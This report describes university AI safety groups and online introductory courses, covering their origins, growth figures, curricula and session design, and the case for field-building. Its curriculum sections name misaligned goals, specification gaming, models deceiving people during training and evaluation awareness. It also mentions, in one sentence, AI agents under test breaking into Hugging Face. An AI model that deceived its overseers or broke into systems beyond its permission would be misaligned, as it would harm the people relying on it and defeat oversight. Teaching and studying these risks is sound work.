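# University AI safety groups and introductory courses as entry points to the field

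## What the groups and courses are, and how they spread after 2021

University AI safety groups are student-run organisations, each on one campus, that offer courses, reading groups, talks and sometimes research projects on AI safety. The field covers technical and policy work to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced artificial intelligence. A few non-profits also run free introductory courses online. For many people, a group or course is their first organised contact with the field. Few of these groups or courses existed before 2021. Five years later, there are groups on dozens of campuses and a professional organisation that supports them.

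The people who run and fund these groups and courses hope that some participants will go on to full-time jobs in AI safety. Some do, but it is much less clear how many, and how many of those would have done so anyway. Most arguments about the groups are ultimately about these two questions.

### Three forms

The loosest form is the student reading group, in which a handful of people choose a paper or blog post, read it and meet to discuss it, usually once a week. There is no teacher or fixed end date, and newcomers catch up on their own. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the Harvard and MIT groups grew in 2022 out of one reading group of about 15 students who met weekly to read papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Reading groups continue where the field is bigger, but they tend to specialise.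 The Oxford group, OAISI, lists one on AI control (how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users), which follows a syllabus and is full. OAISI also holds a weekly dinner where researchers discuss new technical work, and a project evening in the computer science department with pizza and project ideas provided.

An intro fellowship is a part-time introductory discussion course, several weeks long, that a student group runs for other students. Participants apply, and the organisers sort them into small cohorts. Each cohort works through a set curriculum with a facilitator, who leads the discussion and often knows only a little more than the participants. Despite the name, the fellowship is normally unpaid. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes Georgia Tech's version, in which cohorts of six to eight students meet for ninety minutes a week,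 and students can apply to the group's research programmes after six weeks.

Online cohort courses use the same design without a campus. A central organisation takes applications from anywhere and puts people into small groups that meet by video call. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit founded in August 2022, runs the largest free courses of this kind. *EA organization updates November 2024* (2024) advertised one of them, a 12-week course on AI governance that was open to policymakers, researchers and technology professionals, so an online cohort may contain no university students.

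These categories overlap in practice. A student group may copy an online course's curriculum for its own fellowship, or send people to the online course in a term when it has nobody to lead discussions. Organisers also often call a fellowship cohort a "reading group", which makes some early reports confusing.

An invented student, Hanna, illustrates how these programmes can lead to a job in the field. She is in the second year of a computer science degree when her department forwards an email about a free course on AI safety. She gets a place and meets in person for ninety minutes a week, for six weeks, with six other students and a facilitator from the year above. Two of the other students drop out, but Hanna finishes. The organisers then invite her to a reading group on AI control, and the next term they ask her to lead a cohort. In the spring she applies to the Supervised Program for Alignment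 Research (SPAR), a part-time remote programme that matches beginners with experienced researchers, and spends a few months running experiments for one of them. When she finishes her degree, she uses that work to support her application to MATS, a full-time research training programme. After MATS she applies for jobs, such as on an AI company's safety team or at a government institute that tests AI models. If her university had had no group, she could have taken BlueDot's course online and then, perhaps, started a group herself.

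In practice, people skip steps or do them out of order, and many take the introductory course and go no further.

### Cambridge, 2021

Late in 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a loosely structured discussion group. The group had never decided whether members needed to know machine learning, and interested people had nowhere else to go, so beginners sat next to people who had read the literature for years. Keen newcomers came once and did not return, and the experienced members learned little from the discussions.

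In November 2020 one of the local organisers discussed this with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked on governance at OpenAI, and Ngo offered to put together a proper curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The first people to take the course were ten leaders of AI safety groups from several countries. They took it from January to March 2021 in two cohorts of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. The organisers planned for the ten to lead cohorts themselves the next time.

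Ngo revised the readings, and applications for a second, fully online round opened in May. The organisers expected about 50 applications but received around 260. They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. About 120 of those accepted came to at least three quarters of the discussions. The organisers suspected that the pandemic had helped, since many applicants were stuck at home. Some had asked for policy content, so the organisers wrote a short governance track to replace the last three weeks.

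Effective Altruism Cambridge ran these rounds. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its university clubs introduce students to several causes, including global poverty, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction, and many members came to see advanced AI as the most pressing extinction risk. The clubs already had a standard introductory course, a weekly small-group seminar that they called a fellowship. AGISF used the same format, and student AI safety groups adopted the name "fellowship" for their own courses.

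Cambridge added a package that other people could use. The reading list was public, facilitators had a guide to running each session, and before the third round, in early 2022, the organisers offered materials, advice and calls to any local group that wanted to run its own version. This removed most of the difficulty of starting a group, because a student who could not have designed an alignment course could still book a room and lead a discussion of the existing reading list. An organiser who wrote a guide for would-be founders that year counted groups at nine universities running their own versions in the spring term of 2022: Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northwestern, the University of Virginia and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal.

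Meanwhile, the people who had done most of the work on the online course, AGISF, and on a sister course about alternative proteins left their host organization to found BlueDot Impact. They wrote in their launch announcement that they wanted to work only on the courses. They had already spent some months working with teaching specialists to make the discussions livelier, and had compiled a list of things participants could do next. AGISF, which was later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals, was now run by a professional organization. The student groups kept using its readings but were run separately by different people.

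### The separation from effective altruism groups

Most of the groups that the 2022 guide counted as active in AI safety were effective altruism clubs that had added AI to their programme. The guide already described this as a problem, mainly for marketing, since an ordinary computer science student would not associate the words "effective altruism" with computers. A course with AI in its title reached different people. Of the 33 who joined Georgia Tech's fellowship that spring, about 30 had no previous contact with the club that ran it.

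Organisers began to set up groups under an AI safety name, often using methods from effective altruism groups. For example, *The Tree of Life*, the plan for Stanford's group, argues for a group devoted to alignment alone. It credits much of its approach to what Stanford Effective Altruism had learned about recruiting students, and to similar plans from Georgia Tech and Harvard.

Support for organisers took longer to separate from effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's university clubs, had also been pairing AI safety organisers with mentors for two semesters. In December 2023, Covarrubias (2023) explained in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* why this arrangement would not work for long. AI safety groups have to teach technical skills, which effective altruism clubs mostly don't, and they have to explain themselves to the public differently.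 Their needs also change as fast as the field does. Finally, the Centre's programme looked to outsiders as if it was meant for effective altruists, and many future organisers might not be effective altruists. The Centre therefore planned to hire one person to build separate support and move it to an independent organisation, with a target of about six months.

The schedule roughly held. Kairos, a non-profit that funds and mentors organisers of university AI safety groups, says in its account of its history and plans (2026) that it was founded in mid-2024. The mentoring scheme that Covarrubias had sketched ended up at Kairos.

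On 2 October 2024, Covarrubias posted a guide on the EA Forum (2024), effective altruism's main discussion site, with the views of thirteen groups. By then many groups had grown out of effective altruism clubs and become steadily more independent of them, but organisers could not agree on whether a group should actively keep its distance. Some worried that the effective altruism label would put off people interested in AI safety, and vice versa, or that effective altruism's reputation would affect their own. Others pointed out that the two clubs often have the same organisers, who find it motivating to work together. When about 15 organisers voted at a workshop in August 2024, 9 disagreed with the statement that it is fine to hold socials or working sessions jointly with the effective altruism club, and 3.5 agreed.

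The formal break came with Pathfinder, Kairos's programme of mentorship and funding for student organisers. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the programme on 22 July 2025. It replaced Kairos's earlier mentoring scheme and a grant programme at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Pathfinder accepts only groups that work on AI safety or AI policy, and the announcement refers effective altruism groups back to the Centre.

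Kairos is separate from the effective altruism organisations, but it began inside the movement and still posts its plans on the EA Forum. Even so, a student can now found, fund and run an AI safety group without dealing with an effective altruism organisation, which was hardly possible in 2022.

Pathfinder pays for a group's activities, "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza", and graduate students can apply for a stipend for their own time. It pairs each new organiser with an experienced one, who helps with planning and comments on ideas over several weeks. It also offers workshops on recruiting, involving graduate students and leading a course in person, a library of several dozen articles on running a group, and career advice from mentors, many of whom have worked at AI safety organisations. A group that is not a legal entity spends the money with a capped payment card through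 a partner charity, so its organisers don't have to receive grants into their personal bank accounts. Organisers who no longer need a mentor can apply for funding alone. The programme is selective, and Pathfinder (2026) told applicants for autumn 2026 to allow about an hour for the form, which included recording themselves answering two questions.

### Counting groups, organisers and participants

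Nobody keeps a register of these groups, so any estimate of their growth has to combine counts that different people made for different purposes. The early figures are organisers' estimates. The later ones come from Kairos, which counts the people in its own programme, and from the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. Two founders of student groups launched the initiative in July 2026, with funding from Kairos, to find students who might start groups where none exists.

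| Date | Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 9 | University groups that ran AGISF that term | The organiser who wrote the 2022 guide, from personal knowledge |
| Mid-2022 | 16 | University groups with substantial AI safety activity, effective altruism clubs included | The same organiser |
| November 2022 | about 30 | The same | The same organiser, in an update |
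| December 2023 | "dozens" | Active AI safety groups | Covarrubias |
| October 2024 | about 70 | AI safety university groups worldwide | The guide from thirteen groups |
| Autumn 2025 | 65 people at 51 universities in 11 countries | Pathfinder fellows | Kairos, from its own programme |
| July 2026 | 37 of the top 100 | US universities with a group | AI Safety Seeding Initiative, from a list it compiled by hand |
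| 2026 | over 100 a semester | Organisers in Pathfinder | Kairos, from its own programme |

The figures from 2022 to 2024 count groups and show real growth, from few enough for one person to list from memory to too many for anyone to. It is hard to say exactly how steep the growth was, because the 2022 figures include effective altruism clubs that ran an AI reading group on the side, and by 2024 many of those clubs had an independent AI safety group alongside them or had been replaced by one.

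Later figures count universities with Pathfinder fellows instead of groups. The autumn 2025 figure of 51 universities is a minimum for the number with groups, because Pathfinder turns some applicants down and lets experienced organisers take a grant without becoming fellows. It therefore doesn't show that the number of groups had fallen from 70. Kairos also reports a rise from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, but part of that rise is probably people who were already organising and changed funders, because Pathfinder took over the students whom Open Philanthropy used to fund directly. If the autumn 2025 ratio of about five fellows to every four universities still held, 100 organisers would mean roughly 80 universities, but that is a guess.

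The American count is the most useful of the recent ones because it has a denominator. It also shows how patchy the spread has been. The Seeding Initiative lists Duke, the University of Pennsylvania, Johns Hopkins and New York University among the well-known universities without a group, and estimates that even in the top 30, about 200,000 students attend a university without one. However, the 2022 guide listed New York University's effective altruism club among the groups active in AI safety. That activity may have lapsed, or the two lists may define a group differently. Student groups lose their founders to graduation every few years, and the organisers in the 2024 guide named succession as a serious difficulty.

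Course participants far outnumber organisers. That single AGISF round in the summer of 2021 took in more people than Pathfinder had organisers in the autumn of 2025. In 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups had over 230 applicants for one fellowship and enrolled about 130, in 13 cohorts. Georgia Tech's group reports more than 160 applications and 16 cohorts in a year, or between 96 and 128 students. A new group elsewhere may have one cohort of five. Each group counts once regardless of its size, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how many people have taken a course, and an even poorer guide to how many finished it.

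### Outside the United States and Britain

Kairos's reach across eleven countries is the best available sign of how far the model has spread. Its organisers have included students at the University of Turin and at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil. A 2026 directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, lists a student initiative at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and a hub in Buenos Aires that runs courses and reading clubs for students. It also lists communities in Toronto and Tokyo, though the Tokyo one is a monthly study group for the whole city rather than a university group.

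In some countries, national organisations promote AI safety at universities. In France, EffiSciences (2023) described a path for students from first exposure through technical training to research. It also wanted French professors to teach the subject, so that students would not have to choose between an academic career and AI safety. AI Safety Turkey took a lighter approach in autumn 2024, looking for campus representatives who would spend less than two hours a week holding events and acting as its contact at their university (EA Türkiye, 2024).

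Travel has also helped groups spread. Lucy and Josh, the two students who founded the University of British Columbia group, write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the idea came from the Global Challenges Project, a three-day workshop in California in May 2024, where they met people who already ran such groups. Until then they had seen no AI safety community on their campus or anywhere else in Vancouver. Kairos, which has since taken over the workshop series, began its newest effort to start groups, the Seeding Initiative, in the United States alone. Jason Chin, who co-leads the initiative, said in the comments on *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) that the team was too small to do more.

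### The rise in interest in 2026

The sharpest recent growth is in the number of people who want to go beyond an introduction. Kairos reports that SPAR, the research programme Hanna joined in her second year, received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 in the round six months later. It expected to accept well over 500 of the 6,000, so most will have to look elsewhere. Applications to other organisations also rose sharply. Many applicants said they were prompted by events in the news, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

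SPAR takes professionals as well as students, so its application numbers do not measure the student groups. If anything, they complicate the case for the groups, since someone who applies directly to a research programme after reading a news story did not need an intro fellowship, though a campus group may still have told that person where to apply. Kairos says that many of the additional applications seem to be of lower quality, and that the number of strong ones has also grown, but more slowly. It gives no figures for either.

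## What the courses teach and how a session runs

Introductory courses in 2026 still cover many of the ideas on the reading list Richard Ngo compiled for AGISF in 2021. But some topics have been dropped, others have moved to more advanced courses, and participants now spend the weekly meeting quite differently.

### Ngo's curriculum

By late 2022 the list covered eight weeks, the first optional, followed by a project. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* set both the readings and the format. Participants were to prepare for about two hours a week and meet for a ninety-minute discussion in groups of four to six people with similar prior knowledge. They needed to know some statistics and mathematical notation but no machine learning, and Ngo did not try to teach them to program. The table lists each week's question and one of the readings he assigned.

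| Week | Question | One assigned reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | How does a machine learn from data? | A 20-minute video on neural networks by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown |
| 1 | What would AGI be, and is machine learning heading towards it? | Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, on why general methods that use a lot of computing power win in the end |
| 2 | Why might an AI system have goals that its developers did not intend? | *Specification gaming* by Krakovna and colleagues, with examples of systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted |
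| 3 | How could that cause a catastrophe, and what kinds of work could prevent it? | Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes two routes to catastrophe |
| 4 | How can people train AI systems with their own examples and judgements? | A blog post by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions |
| 5 | How can people supervise work that is too hard for them to check? | *AI safety via debate* by Irving and colleagues, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner |
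| 6 | What is happening inside a neural network? | *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues, on how groups of neurons build complex features out of simple ones |
| 7 | What else do people in the field work on, and how does one join them? | Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance |
| 8 (four weeks later) | What can participants do themselves? | None; participants present their projects |

Weeks 1 to 3 cover the case for worrying. The main argument comes in week 2 and has three steps. First, it is hard to write down a reward that captures what people want, so a system can earn a high reward while doing something else. Second, even a system trained on the right reward may learn a different goal, if that goal earned the same reward during training. Third, a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. Week 3 covers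 the possibility that such a system might deceive people during training, which would explain why a company would release it.

The best reason for putting this argument first is that research directions are hard to judge without it. In week 4, participants study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Ngo points out in his notes that RLHF can also reward a model for manipulating or deceiving the person who rates it. Participants who have done week 2 are more likely to notice this weakness in a method that otherwise looks sensible. They can then understand week 5 as a set of attempts to help the person rating.

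The drawback is that participants spent about half the course on arguments about systems that did not yet exist before they saw much of what researchers do. Ngo seems to have known that groups could spend too long on these arguments. He asked them to limit discussion of the reading about when AGI might arrive, because most of the course did not depend on it.

### What changed by 2026

Agent foundations has lost the most space in the curriculum. It is mathematical research on how to describe an AI system that is itself part of the world it reasons about. In 2021 it shared a week with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A year later interpretability had its own week, and Ngo had moved agent foundations to week 7, noting that people disagreed about its relevance to systems based on deep learning. Reynolds records in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that in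 early 2023 governance was the default for that week and agent foundations was only an alternative. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for the March 2024 course, has no session on it.

That June, BlueDot made two smaller changes. It removed week 0 because it had no discussion session and participants confused it with the icebreaker meeting. It also added a session on AI control, making models robust to inputs designed to make them misbehave, and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). According to BlueDot Impact (2024), participants had asked for some of this material, and control had fit poorly in the governance week.

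BlueDot completely rebuilt its courses in 2025. Its staff had decided that the old ones were not comprehensive enough after OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, surprised even experts with its results in coding, mathematics and reasoning. BlueDot says it held more than 50 interviews with experts, who disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards government control of AI training, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to let many people train AI and to make society more resilient. In response, BlueDot organised the new courses around defence in depth, an idea familiar from nuclear reactors, which means building several independent safeguards so that when one fails another may hold. A curriculum built on this idea needs economists, biosecurity experts and treaty negotiators as well as alignment researchers.

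According to BlueDot Impact, most people now take its *AGI Strategy* course first and then specialise, and each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours. Its five units run from the race to build AGI, through the causes of AI progress and the ways AI could do harm, to possible strategies and a plan for the participant's own next steps. In 2022, beginners read about RLHF, debate and interpretability in their first course, but in 2026 the first course covers the technical challenge in only part of one unit, and beginners have to take a second course for the rest. This suits civil servants and lawyers, but computer science students may find it slow.

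BlueDot also revises the course quickly. Earlier in 2026, it built the fourth unit around three layers of defence: prevent dangerous training, constrain dangerous capabilities, and withstand dangerous actions. Participants could choose among threats such as pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The newer outline in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* opens with a unit that includes a response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The outline gives loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse a part each, and its fourth unit covers pacing AI development and objections to the course's arguments.

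The technical material has moved to a 30-hour course in six units, which BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* sets out:

1. The technical challenge with AI.
2. Training safer models, including the choice of training data and ways to teach a model right from wrong.
3. Detecting danger, in which participants study how one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests its models.
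4. Understanding AI, which covers interpretability.
5. Minimising harm, on the assumption that some models will behave badly anyway.
6. Start contributing.

Units 2 and 4 cover much of the same material as Ngo's weeks 4 and 6. An earlier version of unit 2, BlueDot Impact's *Training safer models*, paired a simple explanation of RLHF with a piece on its problems, much as Ngo had. Units 3 and 5 are mostly new. Ngo had little to assign on testing models for dangerous abilities, whereas companies now publish their own methods. Applicants need to know roughly how developers train a language model, and BlueDot considers a two-hour online course enough for that. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* takes longer, about 40 hours, with four to five hours of preparation for each of its six units.

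Some university groups have stayed closer to the original. At MIT, the summer 2026 syllabus in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps Ngo's order almost intact, moving from self-paced machine learning basics through trends, misaligned goals and threat models to oversight and interpretability. The organisers have split misaligned goals into two weeks and added control as a topic. Their governance week now includes tort law and American export controls on China. In the spring version, one week covered ways to test what models can do and tend to do. By summer, that week also covered evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

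Other organisers use a textbook, such as the AI Safety Atlas, which is free online and has nine chapters, video lectures and interactive charts. It draws on more than 650 academic sources. A textbook avoids the shifts in Ngo's list, which sent readers from a blog post to a lecture to a research paper, each written for a different audience. But someone has to rewrite chapters as the field changes, while an organiser with a list can swap one link for another. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* page reports about 100 students a year at the École Normale Supérieure campuses in Paris and Saclay, 30 to 50 in each cohort at the University of British Columbia, and several hundred more through other training programmes. These are the project's own figures, and they count people on courses that use the book, who may not have read much of it.

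### One session, step by step

The second session of BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, "What is AI safety?", is a good example because its plan gives a time for nearly every step. The video call lasts an hour and fifty minutes and uses a shared document with space for eight people. Participants spend two to three hours beforehand on readings and exercises. For one exercise, each participant researches a real case in which an AI system did something its designers did not want.

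Participants spend the first five minutes silently typing open questions about the readings into the document. They then read each other's questions for two minutes and discuss the main ones as a group for eight.

Next they vote on six claims, including that transformative AI will arrive within 15 years, that AIs will compete with humans for resources, and that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. The plan encourages gut responses. They then spend ten minutes in pairs finding out where their votes differed and which beliefs explain the differences. The whole group talks for fifteen minutes, and each person writes down one takeaway.

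After a short break, participants split into pairs. One person explains a case study from memory for seven minutes while the other asks questions, and then they swap. Back in the group, the facilitator picks a few people to explain the case they heard from their partner, which is hard to do without having listened. They cover what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the fault lay in the reward or in the goal that the system learned. The group spends the last fifteen minutes on takeaways, intended actions and feedback.

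Other sessions use role-play. In the first one, participants learn that in 24 hours a fictional company will release an AI system able to do many remote jobs, and that nobody else outside the company knows. They have to agree on a plan. Halfway through, the facilitator reveals that North Korea has stolen the model and is making threats with it.

Facilitators do most of their work before and between these steps. One facilitator of BlueDot's biosecurity course, writing for BlueDot Impact, describes sending a reminder two days ahead and writing out answers to the exercises beforehand, because a worked answer makes it easier to challenge someone's reasoning. During the call, this facilitator visits the breakout rooms on mute, calls on people who have not spoken, and raises a hand when someone has talked for more than a minute or two, to signal that they have about thirty seconds left. At the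 end, participants divide up the next week's exercises so that they don't all prepare the same one, and they can continue the conversation on Slack.

### What was wrong with the 2022 format

Ngo's version left far more to the facilitator. His prompts for the week on misaligned goals included whether humans are misaligned with evolution and when it is useful to say that a chess program has a goal. Either question could fill ninety minutes with a confident facilitator, though a nervous one might have struggled to get participants talking. The course included few activities, one of which was a week 5 game in which participants tried out AI debate themselves.

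BlueDot Impact later listed the format's defects in a post mainly about where the 2022 participants went to work. The curriculum was a static list of resources, and the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. The organisers did not know who had done the reading, or even who had attended, because facilitators mostly ignored the form for reporting it. They were so short of facilitators that they sent last-minute messages to people they knew. Two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then spent three months full-time on logistics.

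BlueDot's staff addressed each of these problems. Participants now tick off and rate readings on a course website, and staff use the ratings to change the list. Participants also do exercises before the session, which they use in timed activities during it. A login system records attendance, and staff break up cohorts with low attendance so that the remaining participants have engaged people to talk to. Paid Teaching Fellows, who each lead five to ten groups and work at least half-time, have replaced the emergency recruits. They have to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot hires them. Automation has cut the logistics of a course to about a fifth of one person's time. According to BlueDot Impact, moving a participant to another group took a staff member five to ten minutes at the start of 2023 and became automatic during that year.

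The savings in staff time are believable and easy to check from inside the organisation, but better teaching is harder to show. Although the plans use methods supported by research on learning, such as recalling material without notes, BlueDot's evidence for its own courses is largely participants' feedback and testimonials. People who enjoyed a course and met interesting peers will praise it whether or not they can explain RLHF a month later. Attendance data doesn't show what they learned either, and breaking up weak cohorts makes the remaining ones look better.

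### Choices that organisers still make differently

Most courses ask people to read beforehand, which leaves the meeting free for discussion but depends on people doing the reading. BlueDot's biosecurity facilitator used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but they still disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared again. The facilitator now asks them to move to another date. MAIA assigns no work outside its meetings. AGISF also had an edition designed for reading in the session, which the Centre for Effective Altruism recommended to organisers who wanted all the reading done within two hours. Reading in the session removes busy students' most common excuse for dropping out, but it limits how much a session can cover. The core readings for Ngo's week 5 take 110 minutes by his own estimates, which would leave ten minutes of a two-hour session for discussion.

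BlueDot has become more selective in admissions, at least for its facilitated courses. In 2022 it offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, about three quarters, at a cost of roughly £440 a student. Careful selection makes for better discussions, because one lost or uninterested person matters a lot in a group of eight. It also turns away people whose applications undersell them, and it makes a course's results harder to interpret, since promising applicants might have done well without the course. A campus group with empty seats has little reason to be strict. Grouping people by what they already know, as Ngo did, gets some of the benefit without rejecting anyone.

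Student facilitators cost little and are already on campus. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Guidance on being a facilitator*, written for its own discussion courses, says first-timers are likely to add a lot if they are reliable, thoughtful and reflective, and that they need not feel comfortable teaching the topic. That is true of keeping a conversation going, but less so when someone in the group confidently misdescribes a paper and nobody present knows better. Payment helps, but it did not solve the shortage of facilitators by itself. AGISF facilitators received $1,000 for eight weeks in early 2022, and BlueDot says it could not find enough of them that year. The later change was to have fewer people facilitate as a job, which gave them more practice.

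Projects have been difficult to run. Ngo asked participants to spend at least ten hours over four weeks on a project, which could be anything from training a small network to criticising one of the readings. But BlueDot's staff recall that participants before 2023 only did the reading phase, so few may have done a project. BlueDot first organised projects in early 2023, but they were unstructured and, by the staff's account, unhelpful. In March 2024 staff regrouped participants by project topic, which confused people and separated them from the cohort they had got to know, so in June they kept the groups together. The project is now a separate 30-hour course that requires coding experience and includes weekly mentoring from an expert. This produces better projects and lets the introductory courses fit into a week. But someone can now finish an introductory course having only read, written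 and talked, so they will know less about whether they would like research.

The last choice is who handles the administration. The Field Building Blog's *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* argues for a central team. Nearly every university group runs an introductory course, and organisers spend most of the term on its logistics instead of learning more themselves or running more ambitious projects. A central team could do that work for many groups at once, as the AI Safety Collab project already does. It could also help a group continue after its founders graduate, because a member with two free hours a week could lead a cohort even if nobody had ten hours to run a club.

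A BlueDot staff member replied that BlueDot had tried this with a few groups and that a third party can create more work than it saves, especially on a small course. Groups wanted their own readings, rooms and facilitators, and each time a facilitator fell ill, one more organisation had to be consulted. The post's author answered that AI Safety Collab had managed with fairly standard courses, and that most groups would compromise if the alternative was no course. Both can be right, because central coordination works when groups accept a standard course, and the groups that most want to customise probably need the least help. Another commenter, who had run courses across Australia and New Zealand, thought national groups would gain most and university groups least, because students who share a campus benefit more from meeting in person.

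BlueDot gives away its course materials. By the end of 2023, it estimated that over 100 local groups used its curricula. According to Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (2026), anyone may adapt the readings, exercises and session documents as long as they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own. A local organiser with enough experience can also run an official cohort for BlueDot's normal pay. Participants in an official cohort must pass BlueDot's admissions process, and the cohort cannot go ahead if too few do.

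### Whether a fixed reading list teaches agreement

Critics of courses like these could object that beginners who follow a set reading list absorb one school's assumptions and come to agree with it without learning to judge its arguments. Ngo's list gives this objection some support. His writing is among the core readings in five of the eight weeks, and Paul Christiano wrote or co-wrote at least six of the core readings in weeks 3 to 5. None of the core readings in the first three weeks argues that the risk is small. One exercise in week 1 mentions the argument that general intelligence is a meaningless concept, along with the reply to it, and participants then have to give three points in support of the reply.

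A newer six-week introductory course from Lens Academy is built around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A participant writes in *Reflections on Lens Academy* that sharing one text made the discussions deeper, and that participants had to write down which claims they doubted. The participant also reports already believing that AI safety was important before joining. The academy's founder says the book is imperfect but makes a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of AI takeover, which is a reason to choose it for persuading people as much as for teaching them.

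Ngo's defence is that he told people to think for themselves. In the introduction to a more advanced curriculum, he warns readers not to assume there is a consensus about any research direction and encourages them to form their own views on whether a technique could work. In his prompts for the introductory course, he asks how the claim that people will eventually build transformative AGI could be false. The voting exercise in BlueDot's 2024 session does more to encourage independent thinking, because it only works if people disagree.

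This answers about half of the objection. Participants get real practice in judging techniques and strategies, where the field itself is divided. They get much less in judging whether the problem is as serious as the field believes, because they have mostly read one side and the other people in the room chose to apply. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) shows another way to frame a course. It introduces the computer scientist Boaz Barak's course with a list of open questions, including what the goal of alignment should be, how to define "scheming" precisely, and whether bad behaviour in an AI system can always be traced to its training data or objectives. BlueDot's current AGI Strategy course covers objections in the fourth of five units, after three units on the case for concern. A strong sceptical essay in the first week would take half an hour to read and give people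 something to test the rest of the course against.

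## The theoretical case for recruiting students, and the objection from short timelines

A student who spends ten hours a week running an introductory course could spend that time learning to do research. The usual reason for running the course, known as the multiplier argument, is that a person has only one career but may be able to bring several others into the field.

An older version of the argument is about money. *Building effective altruism*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that someone who pledges 10% of their income to effective charities can do about twice as much good by also persuading a friend to make the pledge. By 2014, members of Giving What We Can, which collects such pledges, had given more than $6 for every dollar the organisation had spent on building its membership. Careers are harder to add up than donations, because a friend's dollar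 buys as much as one's own, but two people in the same job can differ enormously in what they achieve.

### Bergal's argument and its premises

Asya Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, applied the argument to AI safety careers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026. "Capacity-building" is her employer's term for field-building. She compares spending a little time on direct work, such as research or policy, with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. The second option adds almost a whole career, so it nearly doubles a person's lifetime impact. Bergal concludes that many of the people whom large AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to build field-building organisations.

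The argument has several premises:

- The organiser's own direct work would have been worth less than the work of the people they bring in.
- Deliberate efforts can change what able people do with their careers.
- The new people would not have entered the field anyway, or would have entered later.
- They are about as able as the organiser, or there are enough of them to make up the difference.
- They are ready while their work still matters, and they stay.
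- Their work does more good than harm, and more good than whatever they would have done otherwise.

Bergal mostly defends the second, using surveys and career histories of people already in the field. On the first, she says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work, and offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions. Because her job is to fund field-building, she has seen more of its successes than most people, but she also has a stronger motive to believe in it.

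How much the field loses when someone runs courses instead of doing direct work depends partly on who would do that work in their place. If an organisation can hire someone almost as good, the loss is small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship.

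The same reasoning applies to the recruits, though. When hundreds of people apply for a research job, an applicant from a student group who is hired may only take the place of someone else. According to 80,000 Hours, few applicants have what employers want, and there is often a large gap between the best candidate and the next. If that is right, a group does most of its good by occasionally finding an exceptional person, because another competent applicant adds little.

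### The argument as an inequality

The premises fit into a single inequality. Running a course is the better use of an organiser's time if:

**N × Δp × v × d > w**

- N is the number of participants.
- Δp is the added probability that each of them enters the field because of the course.
- v is the value of an entrant's career, measured in years of the organiser's own direct work. Someone who stays for ten years and is half as useful as the organiser has a v of 5.
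- d is a discount for delay, between 0 and 1.
- w is the number of years of direct work that the organiser gives up.

Suppose that an organiser gives up one year of direct work to teach 60 students. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Δp | v | d | Years of work gained for the one given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2% | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lower added probability | 0.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
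| Less valuable entrants | 2% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both halved | 1% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under the starting assumptions, the course is worth three times what it costs. Halving either the added probability or the value of an entrant still leaves it better than direct work, but halving both makes it worse.

The break-even value of Δp, with everything else as in the first row, is about 0.67%, or one extra entrant for every 150 students. In a group of 60, the organiser has to tell 1.2 extra entrants from the break-even 0.4, which nobody can do by looking at one group's alumni. Organisers also can't observe Δp directly. If six of the 60 find jobs in the field and five of them would have done so anyway, 10% of the participants have entered the field but Δp is under 2%.

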